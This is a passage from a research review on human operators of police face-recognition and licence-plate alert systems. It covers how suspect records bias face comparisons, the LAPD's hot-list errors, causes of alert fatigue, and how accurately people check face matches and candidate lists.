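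The students' growing certainty is perhaps the more worrying result for anyone who designs an operator's screen, and an earlier study found a similar pattern. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Between the first and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, where guessing would give 20%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. A long file on a suspect could likewise make an operator surer of a match without improving the comparison.

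None of these experiments involved face matching, and direct evidence about operators is scarce. Roundtree searched for research on face recognition in emergency services and found only nine qualifying studies, on subjects such as recognising people in masks, identifying disaster victims and detecting anaemia from video. Going by the review's summaries, none measured how much information a responder could use. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite a 2018 experiment in which longer candidate lists reduced accuracy, but it concerned the number of faces rather than the records attached to them. Settling the question would require an experiment that nobody appears to have published, in which researchers show trained operators the same pairs of faces with no record, a short record and a full one, under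 the same deadline, and compare d′ and c.

### How a record changes the comparison

A single line of text can affect a face comparison, even when the operator has plenty of time. To test this, Stewart and Kukucka showed about 150 US adults a robber's face from a surveillance camera beside three candidates that a face-matching program had supposedly found. All three were presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a different biographical detail. One man had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

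Sixty-five participants correctly answered "none of them", and the other 84 picked an innocent man. If the biographies had made no difference, each candidate would have received about 28 of those 84 choices.

| Randomly assigned detail | Times chosen | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions for similar crimes | 43 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the robbery | 22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 19 | 22.6% |

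There is weaker evidence that the details changed how similar the faces looked. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the man with convictions an average similarity rating of 3.53, against 3.14 for the man from the Coast Guard. That difference was statistically significant, but the overall effect of the three biographies on the ratings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Some participants may have seen no extra likeness and reasoned that a convicted robber was more likely to be the right match.

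Twenty-two people accused a man who was in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that participants noticed the prison sentence but missed its dates, and so treated his alibi as a sign of guilt. When later asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors. They had seen six candidates in two tasks, each with a few lines of text. People can evidently skim a record, forget most of it and still let it influence their choice, and an operator with a much longer file will have more to skim.

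There are several reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The participants were not professional examiners. Every face in this part of the experiment belonged to a Black man, while most participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have left more room for bias. The robber was never among the candidates, so the experiment measured only false identifications and can't show whether biography makes people worse at telling faces apart or merely more willing to name someone. On the other hand, the candidates did not look much like the robber. A real search of millions of photographs would find closer lookalikes, and bias tends to be stronger when the evidence is ambiguous.

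Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper suggest that the effect is real. People rated the faces of an adult and a child as more alike when they believed the two were related, and this belief affected their ratings more than actual relatedness did. Professional fingerprint examiners were susceptible too. In a 2006 study, they changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. According to *A Biased Opinion*, people are also more likely to see a fingerprint match when the suspect fits the stereotype for the crime.

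The order of a candidate list is also a form of context, and it comes from the system itself. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were being tested. The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and prepared lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints for each. They put the correct print first, near the top, near the bottom or last, or left it out. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons in this part of the study.

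Examiners were more likely to make a false identification from the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. The correct print's position also affected whether they recognised it, especially when they spent little time on it. Changing its score had no such effect. The experiment is strong evidence because the examiners believed the cases were real. However, Dror and Wertheim did not vary any personal details, so the experiment shows that professionals respond to irrelevant context, but not how they would respond to a criminal record.

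Some forensic examiners reply that background information makes their conclusions more accurate, and it may well do so. A man with five convictions for robbery is, on average, more likely to have committed the next one than a man with none. But someone else will use the same convictions again. Suppose that before any comparison the odds that a candidate is the robber are 1 to 100. The likeness between the faces multiplies the odds by ten, and the convictions multiply them by five. Together they give odds of 50 to 100, a probability of 33%. If the examiner answered "match" partly because of the convictions, a detective who then takes them into account multiplies by five a second time. The odds become 250 to 100, and the probability appears to be 71%.

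Whether a detail is relevant depends on what the operator is deciding. A warning that a man carries a knife doesn't help an operator judge whether two photographs show the same face, but it matters a great deal to the officer who approaches him. A scar, a height or a date of death can help with the comparison. This is a reason to show some parts of the record later rather than delete them.

### When the match is right and the record is wrong

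An operator can compare two faces or two plates correctly and still act on bad information. The best figures come from the audit by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, which recorded 337 recoveries and 161 correctly read plates on vehicles that were not stolen.

News reports turned these counts into a "32.3% error rate", a figure that does not appear in the audit. It is 161 divided by 498, the sum of the wrong alerts and the recoveries, and it depends heavily on the denominator.

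| The 161 wrong alerts as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts plus recoveries | 498 | 32.3% |
| Different plates that triggered an alert | 5,911 | 2.7% |
| All alerts, including repeats | about 50,180 | 0.3% |

The 0.3% is too low to mean much because the alerts include many repeats. When several patrol cars attend the same scene, each can generate an alert for the same plate, and the average plate produced more than eight. The 2.7% is right only if every other entry was correct, which nobody checked. The log lists 4,575 of the plates as "no action taken", but the software also records this when an officer selects nothing. In a further 1,182 cases, officers confirmed the plate but selected an action that did not fit what had happened. Those two groups leave only 154 plates, fewer than the 161 wrong alerts, so the categories must overlap. The 32.3% covers only cases in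 which someone established whether the vehicle was stolen. The error rate among the thousands of others could be higher or lower.

Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* also blames the wrong company. Flock supplied some of the city's pole-mounted cameras, but the alerts in the audit came from Axon's in-car system, and police agencies maintain the hot lists. The audit also doesn't establish 404 Media's claim that officers pulled over all 161 vehicles. It says that further investigation showed the vehicles were not stolen, but in some cases officers may have just checked the patrol car's computer before any stop.

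The Inspector General gives late updates as the main explanation but does not say how many of the 161 cases they caused. The police department blames delays by other agencies, or by owners who don't report that they have their car back. The rules for removing entries make both plausible. Entries in California's state database stay until the agency that made them removes them, and the Los Angeles police can remove only their own. The county sheriff's entries never expire automatically. Entries that Los Angeles officers add by hand expire after three days, which clears out old entries but also drops cars that are still missing.

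Police can act on a listing far from the person who could correct it. 404 Media describes how police in Minnesota stopped Joel Feder, an editor at a motoring website, because a department in California had listed the plate of the car he was reviewing as stolen. The Minnesota officers could read the plate clearly, but they could not tell from it that the entry was wrong.

Los Angeles officers also get little information from an alert. It appears on the patrol car's computer without immediately showing why the plate is on the list, so they must search for the reason, often while following the vehicle. If they believe the vehicle is stolen or its occupants are dangerous, they may make a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and a helicopter, draw their weapons and order the driver out. They used such tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests. The audit does not report how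 often they used them on drivers who had done nothing wrong.

These officers need fewer facts than a crime-centre screen can provide, but they do need the reason for the entry and the date someone last confirmed it. An operator needs the same facts when a face matches that of a man whose warrant a court has withdrawn. Looking at the two photographs again will only confirm that he is the man in the file. To find out that the warrant has been withdrawn, the operator has to check with the court or agency that created the record.

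## Why do operators stop responding to alerts?

Operators may ignore alerts because they no longer believe them, think most aren't worth the time, have grown used to them, or are too busy. More than one of these causes can affect the same operator on the same shift, but each needs a different remedy. A better algorithm won't help an understaffed desk, and if alerts are nearly always wrong, an added operator will soon learn to ignore them too.

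The research comes from laboratories, hospitals, air traffic control and security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer network for intruders. Almost none of it concerns face matching. Alarms in some of these places are far more frequent than in police face matching. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research in which intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. It also reports that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid.

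Researchers also disagree about what counts as fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review, found that many publications never define it, while others variously include slow responses, scepticism, emotional strain and switching the alarm off. A low response rate does not necessarily mean an operator is neglecting alerts, because someone who acts on only 9 of 100 may have opened them all and correctly rejected the other 91. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) distinguishes rejected alerts from neglected ones by defining an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody made any decision.

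### Four explanations

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms lead operators to distrust the system, so they respond slowly or not at all, even to correct alerts. This distrust can persist after the system improves. An operator who has spent a year dismissing bad matches may still dismiss good ones days after the force installs a better algorithm.

An operator can also ignore alerts without feeling distrust. If only one alert in a hundred is correct and each takes ten minutes to check, he may reasonably decide that his time is better spent on other work. He should start responding again as soon as he learns that the alerts have become more accurate or quicker to check.

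Desensitisation is the fading of a response with repetition, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. An operator could become desensitised even to a system whose alerts were always correct.

Operators who simply lack time believe the alerts and would answer them if they could. If this is the cause, unopened alerts should cluster in busy periods, such as when a train's passengers reach the concourse, and disappear in quiet ones.

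| Explanation | The operator should respond less when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Past alerts were false, even if current ones are better | Fewer false alerts, and evidence that the system has improved |
| Reasonable response | Few alerts are correct, or each takes long to check | A higher share of correct alerts, or quicker checks |
| Desensitisation | The same alert has appeared many times | Fewer repeats, or a change in how alerts look and sound |
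| Lack of time | Alerts arrive faster than staff can check them | More staff, or fewer alerts at busy times |

### False alarms, misses and trust

A system that watches for danger can sound an alarm when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance with such a system as the tendency to act when it gives an alert, and reliance on it as the tendency not to act when it gives none. An officer complies when an alert on his phone prompts him to approach a man, and relies on the system when he stops scanning the crowd himself because the phone is quiet.

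In theory, compliance and reliance should be independent. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is correct, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the chance that silence is correct. False alarms should therefore make people slower to act on alerts, and misses should make them watch more closely when there are no alerts.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm. Each of the other groups had a voice alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

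| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to respond to a true alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

The students whose aid gave false alarms still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but they took four times as long as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they did worse at the gauge task than students who had no aid.

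Misses had the narrower effect that the theory predicts. Students whose aid often missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid, but they watched the gauge more closely and did worse at the joystick task. False alarms had a broader effect. Students whose aid gave false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge when no alarm sounded, because that aid never missed a failure. But their joystick error was high even before any alarm sounded, at 243 on the researchers' scale, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or no aid.

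Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to see the whole system as unreliable, both when it sounds an alarm and when it doesn't. If so, people distrust the system more than its errors justify. The extra alarms may instead have distracted the students, or the students may have glanced at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. The last explanation fits less well, because students who had already looked should have responded faster.

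The students in the experiment became worse at telling a failure from normal operation, but their willingness to report one did not change by a statistically significant amount. This doesn't fit the prediction that false alerts only make people more willing to dismiss alerts. With only eight students in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in willingness to report.

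Operators of live face matching get even less balanced feedback on the two kinds of error than the students did. The students' screen flashed red or green after each trial, so they could learn about misses as well as false alarms. At a station, an operator has to check each false alert and perhaps have an awkward conversation, but nobody finds out when the system fails to recognise a wanted man. An operator could therefore lose faith in alerts that are mostly correct and still trust the system when it gives no alert, even if it misses half the people on the watchlist.

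### Air traffic control, where true alerts still got a response

A large share of the alerts that air traffic controllers receive are false, yet controllers do not appear to learn to neglect the true ones. Their software issues a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*) examined the radar records surrounding 495 of these alerts and judged 45% of them false, with rates from 28% to 58% at different centres.

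Controllers at the centres with the highest false alert rates left more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that the ignored alerts were true ones, and responses were no slower. If false alerts breed distrust, these controllers should have ignored more true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In a companion paper on five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) also found no link between a facility's false alert rate and actual losses of safe distance between aircraft.

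Air traffic controllers can safely ignore a false alert because they can see the traffic on radar and have usually noticed the situation before the alert. An operator watching for wanted faces can't make the same check, because the system doesn't show a face until it has issued an alert. When controllers found the geometry of a conflict hard to picture, they complied less with alerts but relied more on the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no conflict. This finding is less reassuring, and it comes from conditions closer to those of the operator watching for faces.

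The result also comes from a system in which 45% of warnings were false, and controllers who stay alert under those conditions might not do so when nearly all warnings are false. In South Wales in 2017–18, about 9% of face matches were correct. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that issued 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 false.

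Researchers disagree about how much the American alert rules need to change. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US aviation regulator, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief, and recommended changes to both the rules and the display. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. But they based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers were right to ignore the alerts. Wickens and colleagues' method is better for that because they judged each alert from the aircraft's tracks.

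### When ignoring an alert is a reasonable bet

The time an operator spends for each correct alert is

checking time per correct alert = minutes per check ÷ positive predictive value

If every check takes two minutes, the cost varies enormously between systems.

| System | Share of alerts that are correct | Checking time per correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia's face-matching trial | 97% | 2 minutes |
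| South Wales face matching, 2017–18 | 9% | 23 minutes |
| One large computer-security operation | 0.01% | 333 hours |

The last row uses the rate reported in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, in which about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. Whether 23 minutes is too long depends on who is on the watchlist. Most people would think it worthwhile to find a man planning a bombing, but perhaps not to find one who had missed a court date over a fine.

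*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment on how a warning's positive predictive value affects response time. Later researchers cite it as evidence that people respond more slowly after repeated false alarms.

But people don't seem to do the calculation above. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, these subjects would respond to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% responded to all of them or none.

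Matching is usually a poor strategy when the alerts all look alike, even though it feels like a fair compromise. South Wales Police had 2,685 alerts in 2017–18, of which 234 were correct. At two minutes each, an operator who checked them all would have spent 90 hours and could have found all 234 people. An operator who matched their response rate to the share of correct alerts would have opened 9% of them at random, spending about eight hours and finding about 20 people. Both would have spent about 23 minutes per person found, so the operator should have checked every alert if finding one person was worth that much time, and none if it wasn't.

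The argument changes if the operator can tell something about an alert before opening it. A thumbnail might show that the watchlist photograph is of a much older man. Skipping that alert saves time at little risk, and an operator who uses good judgement to skip many like it may respond to a share of alerts close to the share that are correct. Agencies can't tell whether an operator skipped alerts through good judgement by counting how many the operator opened.

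Security analysts often describe this kind of selective dismissal. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently gave false positives and two disagreed. The paper's title comes from one analyst's unmeasured estimate that 99% of the alarms at his workplace were false. He added that staff "still have to look at them".

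Most of these alarms were what another analyst called "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects something that has an innocent explanation. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command attackers use to delete part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn off the rule, because a real attack would trigger it in the same way.

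An earlier study found that security staff did not consider false positives a serious problem. Benign triggers may explain this, because the staff might not have counted an alarm as false if the tool had worked as designed. The same ambiguity arises in face matching. If a sex offender commutes past a fixed camera, each alert about him is a correct match, but by the second week it is no more useful to the operator than a wrong one.

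Analysts also had less respect for alarms that came without a reason. Some tools give only a one-sentence description, so the analyst has to work out what triggered the alarm. By the formula above, this makes every check longer and gives staff more reason to skip it. Los Angeles officers face the same kind of delay when they must search for the reason a plate is on the hot list.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites these interviews as evidence that analysts "rationally learn to ignore" kinds of alert that have a harmless local explanation. That reading is plausible, but the interviews record what analysts believe about their work, so they can't show how often an analyst dismissed a real attack as routine. In 2013, thieves stole a huge amount of customers' card data from the American retailer Target after its security staff in Minneapolis did not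 act on a correct alarm passed on by colleagues in Bangalore. Nobody has established why the staff ignored it.

In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) classified real alarms from their own workplace. They classified 83% correctly but could hardly ever give a correct justification. Managers may therefore learn little about whether staff were careless by reading their recorded reasons for dismissing alerts.

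### Repeated alerts and desensitisation

The most detailed test of repetition is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which analysed the electronic records of 112 family doctors and nurses in New York between January 2010 and June 2013. The software issued almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and the typical clinician accepted about one in five. It also issued over 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so that rate could hardly fall further.

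Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician who averages three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one who averages five would accept about 10%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

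This could look like desensitisation, which the researchers tested for separately. They tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders each month. Desensitisation should have produced an early peak followed by a decline. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for older patients showed that pattern, and the decline was probably seasonal, since many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late winter.

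Clinicians may also override a repeated reminder because they remember rejecting it before, not because they have stopped paying attention. A reminder that was wrong for a patient the first time is probably still wrong a few months later. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it.

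Ancker and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a randomised trial of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for medical research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors may have grown used to the alert, or they may have already approached the most suitable patients. The New York result is also uncertain, because the clinicians in that study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and could have been desensitised to reminders in general before the six new ones arrived.

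Ancker and colleagues observed clinicians without controlling the reminders they received. The clinicians who received the most reminders also tended to have sicker patients, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. They also could not check which of the more than one million reminders were useful, so they used repeated reminders as a proxy for uninformative ones.

Experiments that remove alerts can also mislead. The same paper mentions a hospital whose pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists becoming less fatigued or changing their behavior. They originally accepted seven of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would still accept seven of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86%. To show that the pharmacists had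 become more attentive, the hospital would need to compare their responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the removal.

### Lack of time

Ancker and colleagues found no link between clinicians' workload and alert acceptance, but they measured workload as patients and visits per year. A doctor who sees few patients a year may see them all on one busy day each week. The records contained no data on interruptions or time pressure, so the study is weak evidence against lack of time as an explanation.

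Interviews with hospital staff suggest that whether they respond to an alert depends a good deal on timing. Staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record to do something else. One participant said the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them and so felt no fatigue. Nurses in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* could keep up with alarms at some times but not others, depending on their patients, their colleagues and how tired they were.

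More alerts can also affect attention and memory. In a randomised trial cited by Ancker and colleagues, health agencies sent professionals public health messages, and each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and the busiest wards may also have been the most tiring for other reasons.

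Operators sometimes leave alerts unanswered because they receive more than they have time to handle. According to a survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells detection software, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and can't deal with 67% of them. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 149 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. KTVU's *Civil grand jury questions if OPD can accommodate new license plate readers* reports that a civil grand jury found Oakland police could not respond to all of the 11 alerts a day from the city's gunshot detectors. Those alerts are quick to read, but responding to them can take hours of patrol time.

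Staff who can't keep up may switch the alerts off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff disabled or avoided alarms because the burden had proved unsustainable. Oakland's police similarly turned off alerts for stolen plates and vehicles.

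### What applies to identification desks

The evidence best supports the view that people respond less when few alerts are worth acting on, and that clutter and time pressure make this worse. There is little evidence for desensitisation alone. Laboratory studies do find a cry-wolf effect, but it tends to appear as slow, suspicious checking and seems to weaken when people can see the danger for themselves. Most people respond to alerts at about the rate at which the alerts prove true, rather than calculating the best response, and some judge the whole system by its false alarms. An agency should therefore find out how many of its alerts are useful before it redesigns their sound.

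Direct studies of alert fatigue among face-matching operators are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who observed British police and are quoted in *UK Report on Facial Recognition AGAIN notes need for trained human operators*. Two officers usually judged the matches. Many had received some training, but the technology was new to some, who held non-operational roles. Some deferred to the algorithm, while others were sceptical. During one deployment in South Wales, an operator was visibly frustrated that their van was getting few correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city centre were getting more. This shows that operators notice how often alerts are correct, but the researchers did not measure whether the frustration changed anyone's decisions.

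Most recent police deployments produce so few alerts that fatigue from volume seems unlikely. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. An operator there might lose interest because nothing happens, rather than because there is too much to check. Where nearly every alert is correct, the greater danger is that operators accept the rare wrong match.

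The hospital and security findings apply better to number-plate desks, where one car can set off dozens of alerts, and to staff who review matches centrally for thousands of shops. They may also apply to an investigator who searches for faces all day and usually finds nobody. The air traffic control findings fit a border-gate officer, who can look at the traveller as well as the screen, better than they fit someone watching for alerts in a van.

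The students in the laboratory experiments learned the right answer after every trial, but an operator at an identification desk rarely finds out that he has dismissed a correct match, because the person walks away and the log records a false alert. Suppose that 50 of 100 alerts are correct and the operator wrongly dismisses ten of those. As far as he can tell, only 40% were correct. If he adjusts his effort to match, he will check the next hundred less carefully, dismiss more correct alerts, and trust the system even less.

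## How well do people check a face match?

Even an operator who studies every alert carefully will get some wrong, because strangers' faces are hard to compare. In a standard test, people look at two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. The average person errs in 10–30% of these judgments, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Some people consistently score at or near 100%, while others do little better than chance.

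Many people are surprised that strangers' faces are hard to match, because they can pick out a friend even in a blurred photograph. But they have seen the friend's face from many angles and over many years, so they know how it varies. An operator comparing two pictures of unfamiliar faces has to work out whether a difference comes from the lighting, the passage of time or a different person.

How accurately people match faces depends heavily on the photographs. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues describe two well-known tests. On the Glasgow test, 300 untrained people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly, but both photographs of each person came from the same session. The Kent test pairs a passport-style photograph with a student-card photograph, taken on average almost nine months apart. Sixty untrained people judged 66% of those pairs correctly, compared with 50%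 for guessing. Fysh (2017) points out in a doctoral thesis that much of the research uses same-day photographs, which makes it hard to estimate accuracy at a real passport desk. A custody photograph on a watchlist may be several years old, so the Kent figure is probably the better guide to operators' accuracy.

Merino and colleagues then tested how small a face can become before people can no longer match it, by showing them a sharp photograph beside a shrunken one. Accuracy fell from 50.7% with ten pixels between the eyes to 35.9% with five, while confidence fell only from 77% to 71%. OSAC's example of a live system needs 80 pixels, so its operators should seldom see faces this small, but an investigator with a still from a shop's camera may. People apparently don't notice when a picture is too poor to use, so an agency can't count on them to reject it.

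Children's faces are also harder to compare. *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* cites an earlier study in which people who compare faces for a living judged 92% of adult pairs correctly but only 74% of child pairs. A force that adds missing children to its watchlist should expect its operators to make more mistakes with those faces.

### Searching a candidate list

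People do even worse with candidate lists. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested participants with real passport photographs and the software that Australia's passport office used to catch people applying under a second name.

For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with the applicant's previous photograph, which for adults was almost ten years old on average. They shuffled the order, and 36 students then worked through 300 lists each, either choosing a face or answering that the applicant was not on the list.

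The students were right on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. These scores are well above the 11% expected from guessing among the nine possible answers, but below the 50% they would have scored by always answering "not there", which would have caught no fraudsters. The lookalikes were evidently convincing. In an older experiment, people were wrong on about 30% of lists of ten faces, but researchers had picked those faces by hand from a much smaller collection and had photographed the people only minutes apart.

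In a second experiment, passport officers were about as accurate as untrained people. The 24 officers, who checked an average of 60 such lists a day, had 18 seconds for each one. They were right on 48.1% of lists, compared with 47.6% for the 48 untrained people. The officers averaged eight years of service, and those who had served longer were no more accurate. One likely reason is that officers seldom find out whether they were right, so they can repeat the same mistake for years.

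White and colleagues conclude that an agency should halve its software's benchmark accuracy to allow for mistakes by the person who reads the list of possible matches. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark counts searches for people who are in the database, while half of the lists in their study didn't contain the correct face.

### Longer lists, larger databases and better algorithms

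Longer lists of faces make people less accurate, even those with experience. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested inexperienced people and experienced facial reviewers. Both groups made more false identifications, found fewer correct matches, felt less confident and took longer with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. Their correct answers tended to come quickly, and they seemed to guess when a search failed, so an operator's slow choice deserves more suspicion than a quick one.

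Some of the extra false identifications follow from arithmetic. Suppose an operator has a probability p of mistaking any one lookalike for the target, and judges k lookalikes independently. Then

chance that at least one lookalike fools the operator = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Heyer and colleagues used lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. If p is 2%, the formula gives 18%, 64% and 87% for those lengths. The true figures should rise more slowly, because faces further down a list look less like the target. The benefit of a longer list is limited. In a benchmark test on 1.6 million police photographs that White and colleagues describe, leading algorithms put the right person in the top ten for 80% to 97% of targets. Extending the list to 100 could therefore include the right person for at most another 3% to 20% of targets.

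The size of the database also matters because a larger one is more likely to contain somebody who closely resembles the target. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how such lookalikes affect witnesses. Students learned a man's face from several photographs and, after a short break, looked through a police-style line-up of six. In the line-ups without the man, one of the six was the closest lookalike an algorithm could find in a collection of photographs.

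| Photographs searched | Similarity of the lookalike to the man | Students who picked the lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 9% |
| About 24,000 | 0.41 | 20% |

Students correctly reported the man's absence only 37.5% of the time with the largest collection, compared with just under 60% with the smallest. Those who picked somebody from the largest collection were also slightly more confident than those who did so from the collection of 5,000. These percentages do not apply directly to an identification desk, because the students relied on memory, whereas an operator has both pictures on the screen. The largest collection also came from a later release of the photographs and was introduced in the second phase of the experiment, when two of the six men were different. But the mechanism applies to any search, and police search far larger databases. One Michigan search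 compared a shoplifting suspect with about 49 million photographs.

Better algorithms also produce lists that are harder for people to check. In 2024, Clothier and colleagues compared lists from an older algorithm with lists from a newer one based on deep learning, the technique behind modern face matching. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, people using the newer lists made fewer correct selections when the target was present and fewer correct rejections when the target was absent. A weak algorithm may rank a face highly because of the lighting or the tilt of the head, and a person can dismiss that face at a glance, whereas a strong algorithm finds people whose features are alike. The agency may still gain overall, because the strong algorithm puts the right person on the list more often.

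### When commercial algorithms make the mistake

Most of these experiments used older software or face pairs that researchers had chosen to be difficult. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether people can catch the mistakes that current commercial algorithms make. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work.

The researchers took four algorithms with similar accuracy and ran each on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These rates are per comparison, whereas the false positive identification rate is per person checked against a whole watchlist. The four thresholds formed the boundaries of three ranges of similarity score, and from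 each range the researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches, excluding twins.

They also took three pairs that really did show the same person, which made 12 pairs per algorithm. About 200 volunteers judged each algorithm's pairs on a tablet, one pair at a time and in random order, and 801 people took part in all. None were trained in comparing faces or told what the algorithm had decided, and they had no time limit. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The main results count "I am not sure" as "different".

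| Rate of false matches at the edges of the range | Different people wrongly accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle figure for wrong acceptances is back-calculated from d′ and c. Wrong acceptances more than doubled between the lowest and highest ranges. Detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79%, although the paper says at one point that it fell by more than half. Even untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest mistakes, which is a good reason to have a human check. The higher range was harder than a standard test whose pairs human experts had helped to choose, on which people achieve a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75.

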